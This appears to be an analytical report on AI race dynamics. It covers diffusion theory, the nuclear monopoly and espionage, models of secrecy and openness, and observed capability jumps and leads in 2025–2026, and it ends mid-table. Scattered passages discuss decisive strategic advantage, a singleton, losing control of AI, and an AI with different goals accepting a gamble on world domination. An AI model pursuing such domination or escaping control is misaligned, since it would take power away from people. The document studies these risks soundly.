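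The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that nations rise when they adopt a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, across many parts of the economy, and that being first in a few leading industries matters less, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of his book by Wellisz (2024). In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that the historical record led him to focus on diffusion, the spread of a technology among its users, rather than on the common explanation that Britain rose by dominating a few new industries, above all cotton textiles.

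If Ding is right, a country that uses slightly worse AI everywhere might gain more from AI than the country that builds the best systems. Scott Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He writes that the pioneers of electricity, cars and computers grew rich, but the balance of power barely changed, and every developed country now has all three.

Britain's industrial lead is probably a good model for a takeoff that lasts decades, but it is a poor model for one that lasts a few years, because Britain's machines did not design their successors and its rivals had generations to copy them. Britain also never tried to conquer the other industrial powers, so we cannot tell from its history whether it could have done so at the height of its lead.

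### Electricity and the slow growth of military power

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, apply the argument about diffusion to war. They expect a general-purpose technology to take a long time to affect armies, both by changing them in many small ways at once and by raising the output of the factories that supply them. Their main case is electricity. It gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of guns, rather than the electric death rays that writers in the 1890s had predicted. Electrified factories later mass-produced weapons, and American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War.

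American industry did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, about 40 years after the main inventions. The US Navy could have had radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Armies also struggled to keep skilled people. In the years before the First World War, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while private employers paid about $100 for similar skills.

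Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies can widen gaps in military strength, while some other scholars expect them to narrow those gaps because anyone can buy them. Ding and Dafoe's reason is that an army needs a strong civilian industry behind it to use the technologies well. Russia's army sponsored electrical research and had advanced electric mines, but the country had few electricians and relied on foreign parts. In 1914, the Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers at the Battle of Tannenberg. Russia lost the battle partly because its armies had hardly any means of secure communication and the Germans could listen to their orders.

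Russia's general backwardness could also explain that failure, so Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with submarines, a new weapon of the same period that needed only a small group of specialists. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines, entering the war with 18 diesel-electric boats, the best of them as good as any abroad. The comparison is a sensible check, but it covers only two countries and two technologies, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case.

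By one estimate, if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s, some 40 years after the breakthroughs in neural networks of the early 2010s. That estimate assumes that people will have to do the kind of retraining and redesign that slowed the adoption of electricity. AI that can write software, plan logistics and teach its users could do much of this work itself. The estimate is also less relevant to abilities such as hacking, which an attacker can use without first reorganising an army. The case for slow diffusion is strongest where AI depends on factories, officers and existing equipment.

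Industry also matters to Kokotajlo's claim that a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the industrial world. A critic argued that if the Germany of 1939 found itself in 1910, its tanks would be far better than anything else on the battlefield, but it would have too little fuel and ammunition in reserve for a long war. The industries of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel to replace what it used, so the tanks would have stopped. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe first and rebuilt its economy in a year or two, though he conceded that the critic might be right.

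This objection applies more to the thought experiment than to a real frontrunner. A project that reaches advanced AI first will have developed it using existing chips and electricity, so it will already have suppliers. But it could still face shortages if it designed weapons that only new factories could build, or if its rivals controlled the supply of chips. The critic also pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States had an enormous technological advantage over its opponents and still suffered a political defeat.

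### The American nuclear monopoly

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a single project producing a decisive weapon before anyone else. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, dropped two on Japan in August, and remained the only country with such weapons until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. Alexander treats the bomb as an exception among technologies because a country either has it or doesn't. A country without stealth bombers still has ordinary bombers that are a little easier to detect, but a country without nuclear weapons has no slightly weaker substitute that can destroy half a city.

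Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. And by the time anyone understood that a bomb was possible, it was worth a huge investment, so the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI has also attracted huge investment, but companies have been selling and improving weaker AI systems for years, whereas nobody had a use for a weaker atomic bomb.

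One member of Grace's reading group thought the American nuclear monopoly might have amounted to a decisive strategic advantage if the United States had attacked Soviet cities with its few bombs and kept building more while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and American bombers would have had to get past strong air defences. This member also thought that losing a few more cities might only have driven Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

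Nobody can settle whether the United States could have dominated the world, because it never tried. A third reader suggested that a government would refuse a 50-50 gamble between world domination and destruction, while an AI with different goals might accept it. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group within the project would have found it much harder.

The United States held a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years without using it to take over. This is some evidence against the idea that states will attack as soon as they have, or fear losing, a large advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states might wage preventive war to stop a rival from getting decisive AI, and the United States had a comparable motive before its monopoly ended in 1949. But one government's behaviour after an exhausting war is weak grounds for expecting the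 same restraint from every state or company.

The bomb may also differ from AI in two ways that affect the value of a lead. First, the bomb did not help anyone design a better bomb, so the American lead did not speed up further progress as a lead in automated research might. Second, the Soviet Union only had to reach a fixed threshold to end the monopoly. Its first bomb copied a four-year-old American design but could still destroy a city. If AI has a similar threshold, a follower that reaches it late may be safe from domination even while the frontrunner stays far ahead.

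### What spies did to the American lead

Soviet spies shortened the American lead in nuclear weapons, though historians disagree about how much. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union, including two copies of the plutonium bomb design from separate sources. They made up less than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's employees, but some held important positions.

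The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. By that estimate, espionage saved two to three years and cut the American lead from six or seven years to four. The historian Michael Gordin considers it an open question whether espionage saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that they might have worked just as fast without it. But he agrees that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty.

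*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* leans towards Holloway because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, though it treats his estimate as an informed guess. Besides what the spies supplied, Soviet engineers had the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that the American government published five days after the bombing of Hiroshima. It gave them a general guide to separating uranium and a list of the problems they would have to solve. Any estimate of what the spies contributed has to separate their effect from the report's and from the work of Soviet physicists, who were already very good.

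Even if stolen designs sped up the Soviet bomb by only two or three years, that could have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans from intervening. Without the stolen designs, the Korean War might have started later or not at all.

The spies also undermined an attempt to control the bomb through its raw materials. The United States and its allies had bought most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, which made it slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to build the simpler, enriched-uranium bomb. The stolen design showed how to use plutonium, which Soviet reactors could produce from poorer ore. Restrictions on AI chips could fail similarly if a follower stole methods that needed less compute.

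How much espionage could erode a frontrunner's lead in AI depends on what the lead consists of. If it comes from a simple insight, a spy can easily pass that on. Stolen ideas help less if the lead comes mainly from larger computers, and copying documents doesn't transfer an experienced researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing. But a thief with enough computers could use a trained AI model at once, whereas Soviet engineers who had the bomb design still needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium.

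## Theoretical models of secrecy, openness and racing

Spies can shorten a frontrunner's lead, but a project also chooses how much of its work to publish. Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; journal version 2017) whether more openness would be good for the world. He mainly meant releasing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas to everyone as soon as practicable. When projects all have access to these, they differ mainly in their chips and data, so more of them stay close to the frontier. Bostrom thought this would make it harder to keep advanced AI under control, but also harder for a few people to use it to control everyone else.

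### What a lead allows the frontrunner to do

A frontrunner with a comfortable lead can pause to make its system safe, and some of that work may be impossible until the rest of the system exists. In Bostrom's example, a project has a working AI but needs six more months to design, build and test the controls. If the nearest follower is a year behind, the project can take the six months and still be first. If the follower is one month behind, the project would lose its lead by pausing that long, and the new leader may be less careful.

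The number of close competitors matters too. If each one independently has a 10 percent chance of going ahead without adequate controls, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent with two competitors and 65 percent with ten.

Making an AI safe may also reduce its performance. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Whether a frontrunner could accept this slowdown and stay ahead depends on its capability lead, and therefore on the pace of progress. A six-month lead would offset the slowdown only if systems became a hundred times as good in six months.

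A pause uses up the leader's time advantage, so faster progress doesn't let the leader pause for longer. A six-month lead allows a pause of roughly six months, or about 12 months in Gan's two-country model, because the follower had been relying on the leader's ideas.

A lead gives the frontrunner time to be cautious, but it could also use that time to get further ahead. Even a cautious frontrunner still has to deal with the projects that catch up. Bostrom hoped that the frontrunner might use its lead to achieve enough global coordination, perhaps by forming a singleton, to stop anyone from launching a more efficient but less desirable AI.

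The case for openness is that it keeps the race close, which makes it less likely that one developer becomes powerful enough to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. If everyone had AI, he said in 2015, no small group could have "AI superpower". Bostrom agreed that openness would do this and found that attractive. But he also thought that openness would make a singleton less likely, which could be catastrophic if some future technology favours attack over defence. If anyone could cheaply engineer a devastating microorganism and defence remained very expensive, a world of many independent powers would probably see one released eventually.

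He also doubted that many AI systems of similar strength would keep one another in check, because open projects tend to use the same code and their systems might share a flaw. On balance, he thought a closer race would increase existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to favour a close race, because even a small share of an enormous future would be worth far more to them than none.

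One compromise is to publish now and become secretive later. Bostrom thought early openness would have little downside, since ideas published long before the final stage would have spread by then anyway. But if a project can stop publishing at any time, its present openness is not a credible promise to share advanced AI.

### Hardware, last insights and the size of a project

Openness could help either the powers that already dominate the world or a small group of outsiders, depending on what is holding AI back. If the bottleneck is hardware, whoever owns the most chips has the best AI once everyone has the same methods. Chips cost money and governments can restrict them to some extent, so influence over the future would roughly follow existing wealth and power. Bostrom thought a small group was more likely to make a critical discovery than to gain control of most of the world's computing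 power.

The result is different if the world already has enough chips for superintelligence and lacks only one idea. Anyone who finds the idea can then combine it with everything others have published, so openness makes it more likely that a small group gains control of the future.

Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose that building the AI takes k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate r per year. Over y years, a lone researcher finds a particular idea with probability

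p = 1 − e^(−ry)

A group of n researchers who share everything with one another finds it with probability

q = 1 − e^(−nry)

Success requires all k ideas, so the lone researcher succeeds with probability p^k and the group with probability q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed. If ry is 0.1, a lone researcher has about a 9.5 percent chance of finding each idea, and a group of ten has about a 63 percent chance:

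| Ideas needed (k) | Lone researcher's chance of success | Chance for a group of ten | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 percent | 63 percent | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.9 percent | 40 percent | 44 times |
| 3 | 0.09 percent | 25 percent | About 290 times |

The group's advantage comes from sharing as well as from numbers. If ten researchers worked separately and in secret, the chance that at least one of them found all three ideas would be about 0.9 percent. When only one idea is needed, the ten have a 63 percent chance of finding it whether they work together or apart.

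Under secrecy, each project has to make every discovery itself, so a small project has almost no chance unless the AI is very simple. Under openness, a small project needs only the last idea, and its chance of finding that idea first is proportional to its size. For example, one group of ten might compete with 100 researchers who each work alone. If everyone works in secret and needs three ideas, the group has a 25 percent chance of success, while the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is about 8 percent. If all but the last idea are public, the odds are ten to one that one of the 100 finds it before the group does.

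A small project that found the last idea would gain a lead only if it kept the idea secret. So the danger that outsiders will suddenly take the lead is greatest when nearly everyone publishes but the project that finds the last idea does not.

Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. It leaves out compute, which explains most of the performance of the best language models in Mertens and colleagues' data. The hardware case, which excludes the lone researcher, is therefore more realistic at present. A new method that needed far less compute could change this quickly, and might also start a discrete takeoff.

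### A race between three companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff without jumps and finds that complete openness would slow a race down. The takeoff begins with AI that automates the engineering of machine learning systems and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. There are three companies, each with compute that doubles every six months. Each company spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, chooses a fixed share to spend on research on stronger AI, and uses the rest to serve customers.

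Any of the three companies might cause a catastrophe, such as losing control of its AI, and that would destroy the value of all three. Part of the danger accumulates for as long as a powerful system is in use, and part comes from each step to a stronger one. Safety research reduces both parts, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay gives safety research more time, but it also adds months of exposure to systems that are already dangerous.

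The companies also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a company's odds of winning it. A company that arrives a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three arrive together.

Each company then has to decide whether another month of delay would be worthwhile. Gan measures the benefit by how much the month reduces cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks over the whole takeoff. For a company acting alone, a month's delay lowers its expected value by 0.25 percent because profits come later, and by another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning get worse. Its research causes only a third of the industry's danger, so slowing down alone removes only a third as much hazard as a general slowdown would. A company would therefore slow down alone only if a month of general slowdown would reduce the hazard by at least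 three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

If a common rule slows all three equally, nobody's odds get worse and the danger falls at every company. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by just 0.25 percent. The results differ enormously:

| Arrangement | Share of compute for research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
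| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Common rule | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |

The research shares have to fall so far because modest cuts achieve little. Halving research from 50 to 25 percent of compute delays the end of the takeoff only from 18 to 22.1 months. One reason is that, in this model, four times as much research compute only doubles the pace of progress. The other is that compute keeps growing, so a company that starts slowly does its later research with more chips. With T for the length of the takeoff in months and x for the research share in percent, Gan's arrival formula becomes

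2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

At x = 25, the right side is about 3.59 and T is 22.1.

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of what real companies would do. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on research, then set the strength of the competition so that they would choose that share. The model therefore takes an 18-month race as given and calculates how much longer the takeoff would last under a common rule.

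The answer depends heavily on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75, the common rule sets research at 0.72 percent, which by the same formula gives a takeoff of about 48 months. The model also leaves out income from customers during the takeoff and doesn't let companies change their research share. Real companies might race through the early stages and slow down near the end, because at full speed three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

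Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one company cuts research to 0.06 percent of its compute, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Extra safety work also has a limited effect when companies remain free to race. If every company has to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, they all put the remaining 75 percent into research, and the probability of catastrophe is still about 54 percent. Gan concludes that audits like those in the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race.

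Shorter takeoffs make the race more intense. Gan varied how long the takeoff would last if companies spent half their compute on research, and kept the competition for the prize equally strong. Companies put 95 percent of their compute into research in takeoffs of 9 or 12 months, but 33 percent in a takeoff of 36 months. He assumed the same total danger in each case, so each month of a shorter takeoff is more dangerous, and finishing a month sooner avoids more danger. At a research share of 50 percent, an extra month adds 6.4 percent of hazard through exposure in the 9-month case but only 2.6 percent in the 18-month case. The safety knowledge gained in that month removes about 11 percent in both cases.

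This suggests that companies would have the least reason to slow down when everyone else had the least time to react. But this result depends on the assumption about total danger, and it concerns only the length of a takeoff, not a sudden jump, which Gan did not model.

### When openness slows a race

Gan then supposes that every company publishes all its findings at once. All three work from one shared frontier and reach the end together, so no company can improve its odds by going faster. Each company's research also advances every company's systems, so it affects the danger as widely as it affects the arrival date. The companies therefore choose the same pace as under the common rule, with an average research share of 0.06 percent. A company doesn't need a lead to pause, because no company loses its position by pausing.

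Bostrom had already noticed some of these incentives. He wrote that a general rule requiring openness might slow AI, since companies would profit less from their own discoveries. He also expected less haste if competitors knew they would share fully in the benefits even after losing the race. But he worried about the final stage, when a competitor might still win by breaking away. His result differs from Gan's mainly because Gan's ideal case excludes such a breakaway.

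Delaying publication brings back some of the race. A company that publishes its findings a few months late has a head start of that length. With Gan's numbers, arriving one month early raises a company's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, and arriving six months early by about 57 percent.

Private research has a similar effect. Gan acknowledges that research outside the shared frontier gives companies a reason to speed up again. A company could use everything its competitors publish and hold back its own best idea. The temptation to do this would be strongest in a discrete takeoff, where one withheld idea might decide the outcome. In a gradual takeoff, a company would have to hold back many ideas to get the same advantage, as in Kokotajlo's model of hoarding.

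Another difficulty is that companies can share findings without sharing chips. Gan assumes that companies with the same findings arrive at the same time. If compute drives most progress at the frontier, the company with the most chips could still pull ahead using methods that everyone has, and it would then have the usual reasons to race.

Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, which also have access to published findings. A foreign project could use all the published work and publish nothing itself. If the three companies then slowed to 0.06 percent, they would give it the lead. Bostrom feared a similar situation, in which careful projects cannot pause because a less careful one has the same methods.

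Even without a foreign rival, one reckless company could undo most of the group's restraint. Gan's three companies fear a catastrophe equally. If one instead ignored the danger and spent 95 percent of its compute on research while the others spent almost nothing, the average research share, which sets the pace of the shared frontier, would be about 32 percent. The arrival formula then gives a takeoff of about 21 months instead of 69.

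Openness can therefore slow a race only if it is nearly complete and immediate, and covers every project that could build the decisive system. Partial openness is easier to achieve, but it can speed the race up, because it brings followers closer to the leader while leaving a reward for getting ahead.

### What rivals know about each other

A project can keep both its progress and its methods secret. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI, each of which can improve its chances by skimping on safety. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also rises when teams know more about each other. Bostrom notes that this holds even if the information doesn't help them design AI.

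In a simple example of an AI race, two teams each have a random skill level between 0 and 1. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher skill minus safety wins. Neither team gains anything if the other wins.

If the teams must choose their safety levels without knowing either team's skill, each does best by choosing 0.5 when the other does the same, and the winning AI is safe half the time. If both skills are public, the weaker team can cut its safety to zero, and the stronger team can stay ahead only by keeping its own safety no higher than its lead in skill. The average lead is a third, so the winning AI is safe only a third of the time. Knowing the skills makes the outcome safer only when the lead is more than 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races.

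The example illustrates Bostrom's point about leads with numbers, since the stronger team can adopt exactly as much safety as it has lead. It could adopt twice as much if the teams were less hostile and each valued a safe victory by the other half as much as its own, because the weaker team would then be less willing to risk disaster to win.

People seem to behave somewhat like the weaker team. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum private risk, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players in a game have much less to lose than a company or government, so this is only weak evidence about a real race.

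The teams in such models make one choice and cannot respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies change their speed at any time and found that better information can make restraint easier. In their model, each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves, but a disaster would end both companies' profits. A disaster is possible only when AI capability is above a safety threshold, and it may become more likely the further capability exceeds that threshold. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the companies can advance at top speed.

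The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of the threshold. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so the two cannot both keep racing at top speed. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, meaning neither company gains by changing its behaviour alone. Both would prefer restraint, but a leader that slows down loses its lead, and it gains from doing so only if the rival stops racing once it has caught up.

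In one example, a leader faces a rival that always races. The leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races immediately and 0.3396 if it waits for the rival to move first, so it has a small but sufficient reason not to wait. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a similar problem between states as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to.

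Hidden progress makes such trust harder. Suppose two companies have an understanding to go slowly, but each sees the other's latest systems only after a fixed lag. One company can then break the understanding and race for the whole lag before its rival notices. If the agreed pace is half of top speed and the lag is six months, the cheater gains a lead worth three months of work at top speed. The rival can then race too, but it cannot go faster than the cheater, so the lead remains.

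Fudenberg and Koh show that the lag makes no difference at low risk, where restraint is impossible anyway, or at high risk, where it is possible however long the lag. At intermediate risk, restraint is possible only if the lag is short enough. To see how short, take the profit and discount rates from one of their examples, an agreed pace of half of top speed, and a constant rate of disaster above the threshold. Restraint is impossible at disaster rates below 0.5 per time unit and always possible from 1 upwards. Counting one time unit as a year, their formula gives these limits in between:

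| Rate of disaster per year above the threshold | Longest lag at which restraint can last |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | About 1 month |
| 0.75 | About 3 months |
| 0.9 | About 7 months |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much more secrecy an agreement can survive when both sides see greater danger. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by having an outside evaluator work inside the company. That would make restraint possible in more cases but would not ensure it, because racing remains a stable outcome at every lag.

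Information is harmful in models where each team chooses only once, because a team that learns a rival is close can use the news only to cut its own safety. When companies can keep adjusting their speed, information is useful because they can also use it to check whether a rival is still holding back. The model with repeated decisions better fits a takeoff of several years, which would give companies many chances to adjust. In a jump that takes days, each project might make only one decision that matters.

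A frontrunner can also reveal its progress without revealing its methods, for example by having an evaluator confirm that it has not passed an agreed level of capability. It would then keep the lead that allows it to pause, and its rivals would have less reason to fear a hidden advance. Bostrom favoured roughly this kind of partial openness. He wanted projects to share their safety techniques and let outsiders supervise their plans and goals, partly because developers can more easily fool themselves about how safe their AI is than about how capable it is.

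### What secrecy is worth in each kind of takeoff

None of these models directly compares a discrete takeoff with a gradual one, but a small extension of Bostrom's project-size model shows why the length of a takeoff matters. Suppose the frontrunner finds the last missing idea and keeps it secret. Each member of a rival group of ten finds it at a rate of 0.1 per year, so the group needs a year on average. The rival has an 8 percent chance of finding the idea in time if the frontrunner completes its takeoff in a month, and a 95 percent chance if the takeoff lasts three years.

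With ten such rivals, the chance that at least one finds the idea within the month rises to 57 percent. The real figures could be higher, because rivals would search harder once they knew a solution existed, and they might steal it, as Soviet spies stole the American bomb design. So a single secret can be decisive in a short takeoff, but mainly if few others are close to finding it.

In a gradual takeoff, the frontrunner has to keep finding new secrets, and it gives up income if it keeps its best systems off the market. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage would require an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap. If progress were gradual, its benefits would spread across borders, and once rival states saw that they were losing, they would still have time to spy on the project or attack it.

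They also doubt that a state could hide a project of this size, since rivals can watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. Better security could put the project in more danger, because rivals that feel threatened and cannot keep up by stealing the work may conclude that force is their only option. This argument assumes that rivals understand what is at stake, which is less certain before a discrete takeoff.

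Secrecy can preserve a lead that a careful frontrunner could use to pause, but it also hides what the frontrunner is doing from the public. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public. People might get no warning of a secret discrete takeoff, whereas in a gradual one they would at least see the weaker systems that companies release.

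The table compares a world in which all projects keep their methods and progress secret with one in which they publish them. It applies the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh to gradual takeoffs because capability rises without jumps in both models.

| For whom | Takeoff | What secrecy is worth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | Discrete | A great deal, because it may finish before any rival finds the missing idea | Model: the extension of Bostrom's project-size model |
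| Frontrunner | Gradual | Much less, because rivals have time to find the same ideas and to interfere | Model for finding the ideas; argument by Katzke and Futerman for interference |
| Follower | Discrete | Harmful, above all to a small project that would have to find every idea itself | Model: Bostrom's project-size model |
| Follower | Gradual | Mostly harmful, because it cannot copy the leader, although it can hide a breach of an agreement | Argument for copying; model by Fudenberg and Koh for hidden breaches |
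| Public | Discrete | Mixed, because a careful frontrunner can pause but a small group may take control without warning | Argument: Bostrom |
| Public | Gradual | Mostly harmful, because companies keep racing for the prize and find it harder to trust one another's restraint | Models: Gan, if the alternative is complete and immediate sharing, and Fudenberg and Koh, at intermediate risk |

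## Observed jumps and leads among AI developers in 2025 and 2026

How much a project can gain from secrecy depends partly on whether capability arrives in jumps, as it seems to on some recent tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment and that the best AI models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both 2026).

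Progress in hacking looked just as abrupt. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model had completed it until April 2026, when AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over AISI's hardest test network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Nobody had deliberately planted a way into the network, and both models did original security research to get in. The test was still easier than a real attack, because no defenders were at work, the models' safeguards were off and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

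### How steady progress can produce a jump

A test score can leap while the ability behind it rises smoothly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another government testing body, uses a formula that makes this easy to see. CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Suppose all the tasks in a test are equally hard, and a model's ability starts 5 units below their difficulty. If ability rises in steps of 2 units, the score goes from 0.7 percent to 5, 27, 73, 95 and 99 percent. Most of the increase comes in the three middle steps, although every step adds the same amount of ability.

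This explains part of the jump on ARC-AGI-3, but probably not all of it. Going from 1 to 79 percent multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 370. On CAISI's scale, the best American models improved their odds only about 13-fold between August 2025 and April 2026, also about eight months. At that pace, a score of 1 percent would have risen to about 12 percent. The comparison is rough, because it treats the ARC-AGI-3 score as a success rate on equally hard tasks. But it suggests that models improved much faster on this kind of problem than they did in general, perhaps because developers started working on it once the test existed.

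Long attacks exaggerate small gains even more. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 90 percent of the time completes 3 percent of its attempts. At 95 percent per step it completes 19 percent, and at 99 percent it completes 72 percent. AISI's results fit this pattern. Mythos Preview got through 22 steps of The Last Ones on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. That is a gain of less than 40 percent, but Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Opus 4.6 never did.

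The jump is real for an attacker who needs control of the whole network, because a partial attack doesn't provide it. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that some abilities are of little use until they are complete. But someone who had been counting the steps completed would have expected the first full attack, which fits Christiano's view.

The measured gain from the same upgrade can also vary widely between tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra always beat AISI's hardest network, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security evaluation of the same two models, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

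METR's measure of task length, which Tadepalli used to estimate capability growth, avoids some of these distortions because it has no maximum. It is the length, in hours of skilled human work, of the longest tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. Chan and colleagues say this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024, while Tadepalli gives a range of four to seven months. By either estimate, progress is fast and may have sped up, but the trend has no break like the one on ARC-AGI-3.

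A steady trend of this kind is enough to make test scores jump. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a model that can manage five-hour tasks is followed eight months later by one that can manage 20-hour tasks. Scores on a test of only 20-hour tasks would rise little at first and then steeply.

AISI tracks task length for hacking in the same way, but requires an 80 percent success rate. It estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and cut this to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the earlier trends. Some of the apparent speed depends on test conditions, since AISI also found that raising an agent's compute limit changes both its measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to move.

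Combining many tests gives the smoothest curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines tests this way, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason before answering. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. However, a combined index tends to hide a jump in any single ability, and some abilities could be enough to matter on their own, as Sotala argued about biological warfare.

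So far, the evidence looks much more like a gradual takeoff than a discrete one, because before each of these advances people were already using systems that were only somewhat weaker. But the intervals between systems are short. The first model that could finish a small, weakly defended network came about eight months before models that reliably beat a hardened one, which leaves little time to replace old software or train staff.

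### How far apart the leading companies are

The leading American companies are close together. Among models released by late April 2026, OpenAI's best was 2.7 points ahead of Google's on Epoch AI's index, 3.2 ahead of Anthropic's and 4.2 ahead of Meta's. At 14 points of progress a year, these leads amount to roughly two to four months. The margins of error overlap, so even the order is uncertain.

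In hacking, the lead was even shorter. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and performed about as well, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Both were far ahead of earlier models, but neither company had that advantage to itself for more than a few weeks. A jump that comes from general progress shared by several companies may not give any of them much of a lead.

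By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Their order on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the setup. Fable led on the standard one, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. High scores are also limited evidence that a model can do useful work. When Epoch AI gave six models, including these two, real tasks from its staff's work, none met its standard for an employee.

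The order could change again as the companies buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both rates continued for two years, Anthropic's spending would grow 16-fold and OpenAI's ninefold.

### The gap between the United States and China

Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models reached the same scores an average of 7 months later, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

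Estimates for a single model can differ almost as much. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, several organisations measured how far it was behind the frontier. CAISI used 16 benchmarks that it had chosen before seeing the results. The think tank CFR quotes DeepSeek's own, more modest assessment. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares V4 with older American models on short hacking tasks and on The Last Ones.

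| Basis for the estimate | How far V4 was behind |
|---|---|
| Benchmark results reported by DeepSeek, as CAISI interprets them | About 2 months |
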